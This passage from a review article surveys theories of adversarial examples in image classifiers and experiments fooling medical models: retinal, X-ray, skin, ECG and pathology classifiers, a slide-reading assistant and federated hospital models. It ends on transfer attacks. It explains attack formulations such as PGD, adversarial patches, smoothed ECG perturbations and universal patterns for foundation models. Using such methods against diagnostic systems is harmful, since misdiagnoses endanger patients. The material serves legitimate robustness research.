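*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that any classifier with more than two classes can reasonably be expected to meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet. A class with $U = 1$ consists of pure static, but neighbouring pixels in photographs nearly match, so a class of photographs occupies only a tiny part of the cube. If a class evenly filled a smaller cube with sides 99% as long, $U$ would be about $10^{657}$ for 150,528 values. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the formula works only for $U$ up to about $10^{274}$, so the theorem would not prove that the class is vulnerable, though it might still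 be. The formula also gives no guarantee for the common $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, even when $U$ is 1.

Human vision offers a way to check the theorem's assumptions, because the theorem covers any rule that labels every image, including a person's judgment. If photographs met its conditions with a small $U$, an invisible change would be enough to make people label most of them differently. People's labels are not perfectly stable, but they are far more stable than that, so photographs must be too concentrated to meet those conditions.

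*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) turned this reasoning into a proof. If a classifier makes few errors under $L_2$ perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set that takes up at most a fraction $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ of the region the classifier assigns to that class. For $n = 784$ inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that fraction is about $10^{-34}$. Conversely, if each class concentrates in its own small set and the sets are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, though the proof gives no general way to find it.

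Measurements also suggest that today's classifiers are well short of any geometric limit on robustness. Gilmer and colleagues described a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real convolutional network had fewer errors (0.7%), but their average distance was only 1.3. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the geometric effect on real image collections and also concluded that geometry can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. Geometry may still explain why some collections are harder to defend than others. Shafahi and colleagues compared enlarged MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of inputs (3,136 and 3,072). The classifier for the more varied photographs was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

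*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images people recognise as that class. Because it has so many dimensions, a network's "gibbon" set can pass close to almost any picture of a panda.

### Patterns that people do not use

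The geometric results leave open what a network responds to when a perturbation fools it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that it responds to real evidence. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

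$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A faint texture that is more common in cats than in dogs could help a network tell them apart without being robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the shape of an ear over such a texture.

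Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the network output that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class, so that a picture of a cat, say, now carries the label "dog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on clean images with correct labels.

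To a person, the new training set is simply mislabelled. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should learn nothing useful from them. The table gives its accuracy on the clean test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
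| Altered, same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed-target result in the last row is more convincing than the random-target result, because with random targets a trace of the target's visible features might leak into the perturbation and help a little. With fixed targets, every cat might be labeled "dog", so a network that learned what cats look like would call clean cats dogs and score close to zero. Accuracy of 43.7% means that the network often relied more on the invisible pattern than on the visible animal.

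Ilyas and colleagues also built images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was fairly robust to attacks, although its training included no adversarial examples. A network trained on images built from an ordinary network's features classified unaltered images well but had almost no robustness.

Some adversarial examples are quirks and do not work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns should be called features at all, because the original experiments extracted them from supervised models.

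Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical collections with a budget of 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, which stops a common class from dominating the result. Networks trained only on the mislabelled images reached 59.24% on clean tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, these networks fell to 0% on every collection. Adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74%:

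| Images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| Retinal scans | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| CT slices of organs | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

The evidence for the account is the accuracy on clean images. The fall to 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks trained normally on the correct labels also fell to practically zero. The figures for chest X-rays and breast ultrasound need a different baseline from the rest because these tasks have only two classes, so a program that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50% under any attack.

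Adversarial training somewhat lowered accuracy on unaltered images in these collections, but for most collections it raised accuracy when the researchers blurred the images or added noise. On the retinal scans, average accuracy under such changes rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. The effects may differ in size in clinical software, because all the images were only 32 by 32 pixels and all the networks were the same type of convolutional network.

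### Too little data, or too little room

A simpler explanation is that networks are trained on too few examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an accurate one.

The clearest demonstration is a second network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the two spheres. It squares its hidden values, so its boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if they all lie between 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of new training points, all 500 ended up in that range and the network had no adversarial examples. With one million points, 325 were outside the range, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. The errors from the wrong coefficients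 cancel out at a typical point, but an attacker looks for a point where they don't.

More data was enough there because the network's design suited the task. The more conventional network was trained on 50 million different points from the same spheres and still had errors close to most inputs. The result with the mislabelled images is also hard to explain by a lack of data. If the fooling patterns were accidents of a small training set, they should not have helped a new network classify images that were in neither network's training data. Combining separately trained networks should also average out such accidents, but when Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, FGSM still produced an error rate of 91.1%.

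Superposition, the newest of these accounts, places the weakness inside the network. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a common image network, reads 1,000 class scores from such a layer, so some of the directions have to overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with all directions of length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

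$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

When a feature is active, it slightly changes the readings of the features it overlaps with. The sum of these changes to one feature's reading is called interference, and it stays small on natural images because few features are active at once. But if an attack raises 200 irrelevant features by 0.05 each, and each overlaps with "gibbon" by 0.05, then each adds only 0.0025 to the gibbon reading but together they add 0.5, just as many small pixel changes add up in the linear argument.

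Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the highest total, so the researchers could recompute it after every attack. Attacks worked when the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, but when it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. PGD's perturbations also closely matched the direction the researchers calculated from the overlaps. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the network was linear, so the calculated direction is the gradient of the gap between two class scores.

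The overlaps may also help explain why attacks transfer between networks. Attacks made for one network also fooled a separately trained one 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced the networks into the same internal arrangement.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer to vision transformers for CIFAR-10 and compared the overlaps between classes with how attacks shifted the class scores. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded in the wider network, so something other than these overlaps must have shaped most of them. They call superposition a sufficient but not a necessary cause.

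In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suspect that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small models that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal values as a short list of features, and found that these worked better on adversarially trained versions. Nobody yet has a method for reducing superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness improves.

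The result with mislabelled images is consistent with both superposition and non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis explain it by saying that a perturbation activates mixtures of useful features, from which a new network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues found that changing the images changed robustness even when the training method stayed the same, as expected if the fragility comes from the data. Crowded internal directions could also cause fragility, in which case adding dimensions should help even with the same data, as it did in the artificial task. The two causes can coexist, but the evidence for the first comes from photographs and the strongest evidence for the second comes from toy models.

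### Is gradient descent to blame?

Attackers and training software both use gradients, which makes it tempting to blame the training method. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argue that the two are inseparable. For a first layer that computes $a = Wx$, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$. Then

$$\nabla_W L = g\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x L = W^\top g.$$

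Both gradients contain $g$, so Katzir and Elovici conclude that removing this signal to block targeted attacks would also stop the network from learning.

Defensive distillation makes a network so confident in its predictions that the gradient for the true class shrinks to almost nothing, which stops FGSM. But if the attacker targets a particular wrong class, the coefficients $p_k - y_k$ become about +1 for the predicted class and −1 for the target, so the gradient is no longer close to zero. This explains well why hiding gradients fails, but it concerns how attackers find adversarial examples and doesn't show that training by gradient descent creates them.

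Adversarial examples also occur in classifiers that were not trained by gradient descent. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* proves that they occur in untrained convolutional networks with random weights. Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest stored example, fails on the two concentric spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to others on its own. With radii of 1 and 1.3, the typical distance from an outer point is 1.64 to an inner point and 1.84 to another outer point.

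Gradient descent can also lead to a classifier without the weakness, as it did for the squaring network with unlimited data. The quantity being minimised matters more than the use of gradient descent. Gilmer and colleagues started that network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. Errors that random inputs almost never trigger add very little to the average loss, so any method that minimises only that loss gains little by removing them.

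Differentiability mainly reduces the computation an attacker needs to search for an adversarial example. Without the backward pass, an attacker who nudged one value of a 224 by 224 colour image at a time would need 150,529 forward passes to estimate a single input gradient. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty as something that could prevent attacks in practice even where adversarial examples exist. However, an attacker can reduce this difficulty by computing gradients on a surrogate model instead.

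## Experiments on medical classifiers

Many diagnostic classifiers are ordinary image networks retrained on medical images, so there is little reason to expect them to resist the attacks that fool the originals. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested this on three well-known tasks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. For each task, they used public images to retrain a separate copy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. The first copy determines from a photograph of the retina whether a patient's diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, is severe enough to refer to a specialist. The second detects pneumothorax, in which air around a lung makes it collapse, on chest X-rays. The third distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in close-up photographs of the skin.

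### Retinas, lungs and skin

The main attack was PGD with 20 steps and ε = 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It aimed at the wrong diagnosis for every image. Finlayson and colleagues also made adversarial patches, which are plainly visible but need no knowledge of the image they will cover. The search for a patch $p$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P\big(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\big],$$

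where $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants and $A$ pastes the patch onto image $x$ at location $l$, with rotation and scaling $t$. Averaging over images, locations and rotations yields one patch for every patient.

They computed each attack twice, once on the target network itself and once on a surrogate with the same architecture. The table gives accuracy, followed by AUROC:

| Test images | Retinopathy | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
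|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0%, 0.910 | 94.9%, 0.937 | 87.6%, 0.858 |
| PGD, full access | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
| PGD, surrogate | 0.01%, 0.002 | 15.1%, 0.014 | 37.9%, 0.071 |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5%, 0.828 | 92.1%, 0.539 | 67.5%, 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, full access | 0.3%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, surrogate | 3.9%, 0.000 | 9.7%, 0.004 | 1.4%, 0.000 |

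When the attacker had full access, PGD also made the networks assign an average confidence of 100% to their wrong predictions. Attacks built on a surrogate were nearly as effective, but they assumed a surrogate with the same architecture as the target, which favors the attacker. How well medical attacks transfer also depends on several other factors.

The patches from real images served as a control, because a patch might fool a classifier simply by hiding the lesion or by adding genuine signs of the other diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues cut these patches from the images that the classifier assigned most confidently to the target class, and pasted them in at the same scale as the adversarial patches. On the retinal photographs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.828 with the control patches and 0.000 with the adversarial ones, so neither hiding the lesion nor adding real evidence fully accounts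 for the adversarial patches' effect.

The control is less clean for the other two tasks, chest X-rays and skin photographs, because the real patch also ruined the ranking of the images. On chest X-rays, it left accuracy at 92.1% but lowered the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539, barely better than guessing. Accuracy can be that high with such a low AUROC only if one class makes up most of the test set. Unlike the adversarial patches, the real patch did not reverse the ranking.

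The PGD attacks always targeted the wrong answer, so the experiment covers both false negatives and false positives. A patient whose retinopathy is missed gets no referral and may lose sight that treatment would have saved. A missed pneumothorax can kill within hours, and a missed melanoma has time to spread. With a false positive, a healthy patient gets an unnecessary eye examination, further chest imaging or perhaps a drain, or surgery to remove a harmless mole. Unnecessary procedures bring in money, so someone might also have a motive to cause them.

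An attacker with access to the image file could replace it with another patient's image instead of perturbing it. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones to detect the swap. A faint perturbation leaves those individual features in place. Hospitals also take images from standard positions with standard exposures, so a perturbation does not have to withstand the changes in light and angle that it would on a road sign.

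### Easy to fool, easy to detect

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for the same three tasks with much smaller budgets. When PGD could change each pixel by at most one brightness level (1/255), accuracy fell to 0% on the retinal photographs and X-rays and to 0.43% on the skin photographs. With a limit of 0.3 levels, accuracy on the X-rays was still only 0.56%. It was even lower when the X-ray classifier had to choose among three findings (0.30%) or four (0.08%) instead of two. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change of 0.3 levels, though hospital X-ray files often store finer levels.

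Classifiers for other kinds of scan do little better. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that perturbations of about one brightness level (ε = 0.004) reduced accuracy to 6.4% on MRI scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 25.6% on CT scans.

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than photographs, which they say often need a budget above 8/255. The comparison is weak because the figure for photographs comes from another paper's targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular class out of a thousand, whereas a two-class medical network has only one wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, fooled a leading ImageNet network on every photograph with a budget of one brightness level, the same budget that was enough against the medical networks. The X-ray result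 is also questionable because the classifier, though 94% accurate on unaltered images, had an AUROC of only 0.61 and so had learned little about pneumothorax.

Yao, He and colleagues (2020) made a better comparison in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*. They used the same network design and the same budget (1/256) on retinal images and CIFAR-10 photographs, and measured how far an attack could push the network's internal values, or features. In a late layer, the average feature rose from 0.375 to 2.048 on the retinal images, but only from 0.190 to 0.264 on the photographs. Medical features seem easier to move, although some of the gap may come from image size, since CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels and give an attacker few values to change.

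Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the fragility. First, medical images are full of biological texture, and the researchers' maps of the input gradient show larger sensitive areas in these images than in photographs, many of them away from the lesion. They put more weight on the second reason, that a network built to distinguish a thousand kinds of object is far too complex for a yes-or-no diagnosis. They argue that its loss therefore rises very steeply around each image, so a tiny change to the image is enough to alter the diagnosis. Their plots of the loss around selected images look much steeper for medical images than for photographs. But all their classifiers were ResNet-50s, and training smaller networks on the same tasks would have tested the second explanation directly.

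Software could detect the altered medical images surprisingly easily. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on features from the network's second-to-last layer. One detector measured how close an image's features were to those of training images from the same class, and it separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC above 0.99 for every attack and every task. Detectors trained only on FGSM examples also recognised the other attacks perfectly. On photographs, similar detectors often scored below 0.80 against some attacks.

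Being easy to fool and being easy to detect turn out to have the same cause, and Yao and colleagues derived part of it. Take a network with two classes, and let $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ be the weights from feature $z_i$ to the scores of class 0 and class 1. If the attacker is aiming at class 1, which currently has probability $p_1$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1}).$$

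Only the factor $1-p_1$ changes during the attack, and it is the same for every feature. Suppose two features have weights of 0.2 and 0.5 for "healthy" and 0.6 and −0.1 for "diseased". An attack aiming at "diseased" pushes them in the direction (0.4, −0.6) at every step. These pushes add up and move the features far outside the region where real images lie.

With more than two classes, the direction depends on how the probability is spread among them, so it can change during the attack. This suggests that the high detection rates may depend as much on the number of classes as on the images being medical. Ma and colleagues tested detection only on two-class tasks. A natural check would be to test it on a classifier that separates only cats from dogs.

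Yao and colleagues tested detectors against attackers who knew about them. They added a term to the attack that kept the altered features close to normal ones. Every detector they tested then performed worse, and several did worse than guessing.

### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity over time. Smartwatches and implanted monitors now produce far more ECGs than doctors can read, so automatic classification is attractive. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a public competition in 2017. The competition data contain 8,528 recordings from a single pair of electrodes, lasting from 9 to about 60 seconds: 5,076 normal, 758 with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), 2,415 with other rhythms and 279 that are mostly noise. The network classified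 88% of the test recordings correctly.

Ordinary PGD fooled the ECG classifier but left patterns in the signal that a heart could not produce. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it shifts most points on the trace up or down by the full perturbation budget, with abrupt jumps in between. These jumps look like faint grain in a photograph, but like square waves on a smooth ECG trace.

Smoothing the perturbation afterwards would remove the jumps, but also much of the attack. Han and colleagues put the smoothing inside the search instead. They wrote the altered recording as

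$$x_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta * K_i,$$

where each $K_i$ is a bell-shaped set of weights that averages a point with its neighbours, and ran PGD on $\theta$. A small example shows the effect. Suppose the smoothing gives each point half of its own change plus a quarter of each neighbour's. A perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 then cancels completely (5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 0), while a run of +10s keeps its full size. Gradient steps on $\theta$ therefore favor slow changes, which survive the averaging.

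Han and colleagues used five sets of weights, covering 5 to 19 neighbouring points, and 40 steps of PGD. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings the network had classified correctly, and two specialists almost always put an altered recording in the same class as its original. The success rate is lower than on medical images, perhaps because smoothing rules out many of the perturbations that would have worked.

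The network also misclassifies many recordings close to the altered ones. Han and colleagues added random noise to one altered recording and smoothed the result, repeating this 1,000 times. The network got all 1,000 versions wrong. Across the test set, the same treatment still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings that the attack had changed successfully. Joining the left half of one altered recording to the right half of another also produced adversarial examples, provided the two lines crossed at the join.

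For recordings with atrial fibrillation, the attack always aimed for a classification of "normal". A patient misclassified this way may go without drugs that prevent strokes, while the reverse error could put a healthy person on blood thinners and cause bleeding. The harm from a case missed by a wearable device is less certain. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) cites a randomised trial in people at risk of stroke, in which continuous monitoring for atrial fibrillation did not reduce the number of strokes.

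Wiedeman and Wang also tested the smoothed attack on hospital-style recordings with 12 channels and nine classes. Adversarial training helped, but it considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings. An independent attack, *ECGadv* (2019), also replaced the $L_2$ measure usual for images with one based on smoothness, because most people found the resulting changes harder to notice.

### Tissue slides and vision transformers

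Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles, classifies each one and averages the results. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a ResNet with a vision transformer on two such tasks. The first was to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer, with training on slides from 897 patients in a public collection and testing on slides from 249 patients from Aachen. The second was to distinguish two subtypes of stomach cancer, with 191 patients for training and 249 from Bern for testing.

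The two designs did equally well on unaltered slides. Under PGD they diverged, as these AUROCs show:

| PGD budget ε | Kidney, ResNet | Kidney, transformer | Stomach, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

The transformer was also significantly more robust than the ResNet on stomach cancer. To test whether size or more pretraining explained this, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried a larger convolutional network with more pretraining, but it was about as fragile as the ResNet. The transformer had smaller input gradients, and its features for the different subtypes lay further apart. Its robustness also counts against the idea that medical networks are fragile because they have too many weights, since the transformer has many weights too.

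Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call vision transformers inherently robust and recommend them for clinical products, but their results across attack budgets do not support so broad a claim. A budget of 0.0015 on a 0-to-1 scale is about 0.4 brightness levels, far below what a person could see. At a budget of 0.1, PGD changed the transformer's answer on 61% of tiles and the ResNet's on 64%, so the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. Even 64% is oddly low for an undefended ResNet at such a large budget, which suggests that the attack was not at full strength. Adversarial training also protected the classifier more than switching to a transformer did. At the highest budget in the table, an adversarially trained ResNet kept an AUROC of 0.932 on the kidney slides, against 0.827 for the ordinary transformer.

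Newer pathology software makes the question more pressing, because much of it now rests on foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of slides that developers reuse for many tasks. Most are vision transformers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, looked for a single noise pattern that would disrupt such a model on any slide. Their search ignores the diagnosis. It minimises the similarity between the model's features for an image and its features for the same image with the pattern added:

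$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $E$ is the foundation model. With a budget of 20 brightness levels, the pattern reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on one model, UNI2-h, from 97.37% to 12.27% on new images of colorectal tissue. Guessing among the nine tissue types would give 11%. The pattern also greatly reduced accuracy with six other foundation models that Wang and colleagues had not used in the search. Perturbations tailored to individual images reduced accuracy to 0%, but each had little effect on other images.

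The two pathology studies disagree less than they seem to. The 2026 study's budget is about 50 times the largest one in the table above, so a transformer can withstand a change of half a level and still fail at 20. Wang and colleagues describe the altered slides as almost indistinguishable from the originals, which is plausible because stained tissue has a lot of texture that can mask noise. Measured robustness also depends on the attack. The UNI2-h classifier kept 67.2% accuracy under FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it look moderately robust.

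Misidentifying a cancer's subtype can lead to a wrong prognosis or to treatment chosen for a different tumour, and classifying a tumour as normal tissue would miss the cancer. A pathologist who looks at the slide can catch either mistake. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues worry more about software that predicts how a patient will respond to a drug, because nobody can see that response on the slide and an error may not become apparent for months.

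### Image-text models and shared hospital models

Wang and colleagues also tested CONCH, an image-text model for pathology, by having it match images to phrases such as "an image of lymphocytes". A pattern made for another model lowered its accuracy from 79.1% to 69.8%. They then tested SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides and uses CONCH to process the tiles. For this test, they made the pattern using CONCH itself and added it to every tile.

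Across all questions, SlideChat's accuracy fell only slightly, from an already low 54.2% to 49.1%. It fell much more on some questions, from 79.3% to 60.6% on whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors and from 70.4% to 61.2% on progesterone receptors. Doctors use receptor status to decide on hormone treatment, so a false negative could deny a patient a drug that works, and a false positive could lead to years of taking one that doesn't.

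Full access to a medical model becomes more plausible when hospitals train it together. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the weights to a central server. The simplest version, FedAvg, averages them,

$$\theta \leftarrow \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of images at hospital $k$ and $n$ the total, and sends the result back to everyone. Patient records never leave the building, but the finished model sits on every hospital's machines. An intruder at one site can read the weights, compute gradients and prepare images that will fool the same model elsewhere, with no need for a surrogate.

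Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, simulated this with five hospitals and CLIP, a general image-text model trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. They kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained only the last stage, for 50 rounds. The pictures came from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images, which they enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Accuracy under FedAvg was as follows:

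| Test images | Organs on CT (11 classes) | Colorectal tissue (9 classes) | Kidney cells (8 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.1% | 84.7% | 59.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 77.0% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 64.4% | 20.3% | 0.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 49.1% | 12.4% | 0.1% |

These errors vary in seriousness. Labelling colorectal cancer as healthy tissue could lead to a patient's death. Any radiologist would notice a liver labelled as a spleen, though the error could still mislead software that measures organs automatically. Mislabelling a kidney cell's type would mostly distort a laboratory count.

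The organ classifier is probably less robust than it looks. At the middle budget of 0.03, PGD took 10 steps of 0.001, so its gradient steps could move a pixel by at most 0.01, a third of the budget. FGSM, normally the weaker attack, moved every pixel by the full 0.03 and did more damage, reducing accuracy to 56.3%.

Fime and colleagues also tried three variants of FedAvg that keep each hospital's copy closer to the shared model or leave part of it local. With the encoder fixed, all three were less accurate than FedAvg on unaltered images and, on the organ scans, far more fragile. When the hospitals retrained the whole of CLIP on those scans, the order reversed. Under the strongest PGD attack, a variant called FedBN, which leaves some normalisation settings local, kept 89.3% accuracy, and FedAvg had 2.4%. But FedAvg appears to have done worse than guessing in that experiment even before the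 attack. At the weakest attack setting its accuracy was 5.2%, and the attack had succeeded on only 8.8% of images, which implies an accuracy of about 6% on unaltered scans. FedBN's 89.3% is not firm evidence of robustness either, because the attacks took at most 10 small steps.

Fime and colleagues write that perturbations at one hospital spread through the averaging and damage the shared model. Altering a test image does not change any weights, so their description fits poisoning, which they tested separately by planting a backdoor during training. For evasion, the danger is that an intruder at one hospital can study the model that every site runs. If the encoder is fixed, breaking in may not give the attacker much more, since anyone can download CLIP and a search like Wang and colleagues' needs only the encoder.

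### Budgets, data and models

The budgets in these experiments differ by a factor of about 300. The table converts them to brightness levels, assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1 wherever a paper gives ε as a decimal:

| Study | Largest change to any value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, main tests | 0.06 to 0.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.2 to 5 |
| Finlayson and colleagues | 5 |
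| Fime and colleagues | 2.6 to 13 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 |

Researchers took this way of measuring a perturbation from work on photographs, where almost anyone can confirm that an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. Diagnoses are harder to confirm. Finlayson and colleagues note that specialists often disagree about medical images and that an attacker could deliberately choose borderline cases. In such cases, it is difficult to tell whether the classifier made an error. Fime and colleagues checked visibility with a standard measure of image similarity, and by their criterion only perturbations at the smallest of their three budgets were invisible on all three kinds of image.

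Some studies use attacks too weak to reveal much. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed attacks on eye-disease classifiers and found that researchers had borrowed nearly all of them from work on photographs. One study of several types of retinal scan relied on FGSM, and another combined FGSM with plainly visible speckle noise. FGSM can understate a classifier's vulnerability. In Ma and colleagues' results, at one brightness level, it left the skin classifier with 30% accuracy, while PGD left it with 0.43%.

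The studies also overlap more than their number suggests. Finlayson, Ma, Yao and their colleagues all attacked ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, and Ma and colleagues took their images for all three tasks from the same public collections as Finlayson and colleagues. Their agreement shows that the result is repeatable, but gives little evidence that it holds for other hospitals, cameras or networks. The pathology comparison is stronger in this respect because its test slides came from two hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The MedMNIST experiments are the weakest in this respect because enlarging a small picture to 224 by 224 pixels does not restore the detail that a clinician would use, and a classifier trained on such pictures may rely on different patterns from one trained on full scans.

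All the models came from researchers, and none was a product cleared by a regulator for use on patients. A product may use the same kind of network but also check image quality, combine several views or look for particular lesions. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe an experiment by Shah and colleagues that hints at how much such additions could matter. Adversarial retinal images cut the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network by 45%, but that of a hybrid system, which bases its diagnosis on individual lesions, by only 0.6%. However, Shah and colleagues had made the images on a different convolutional network, so the hybrid's accuracy may have held up because the attack did not transfer to it. An attack computed on the hybrid's own gradients might have reduced its accuracy far more.

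## Experiments without access to the model: transfer, queries and physical objects

Most outsiders cannot compute the gradients of a hospital's or company's classifier, but they can compute those of a similar model, estimate the classifier's gradients from its answers, or reuse a pattern that someone else has computed.

### Attacking a surrogate

For a transfer attack, the attacker can train a surrogate or download one. An attacker without labelled data can send images to the target and train the surrogate on the target's outputs. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, considered this impractical for a task as large as ImageNet because it requires too many queries, and studied attacks that never query the target.

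The attack that works best on the surrogate often transfers poorly to other networks. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Dong and colleagues found that replacing FGSM's single step with many small ones raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 72.3% to 100%, but lowered it on a related network, Inception v4, from 28.2% to 22.8%. Taking many small steps fits the perturbation to details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share, much as a network can overfit its training data.

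Momentum reduces this overfitting by making each step depend on all the earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

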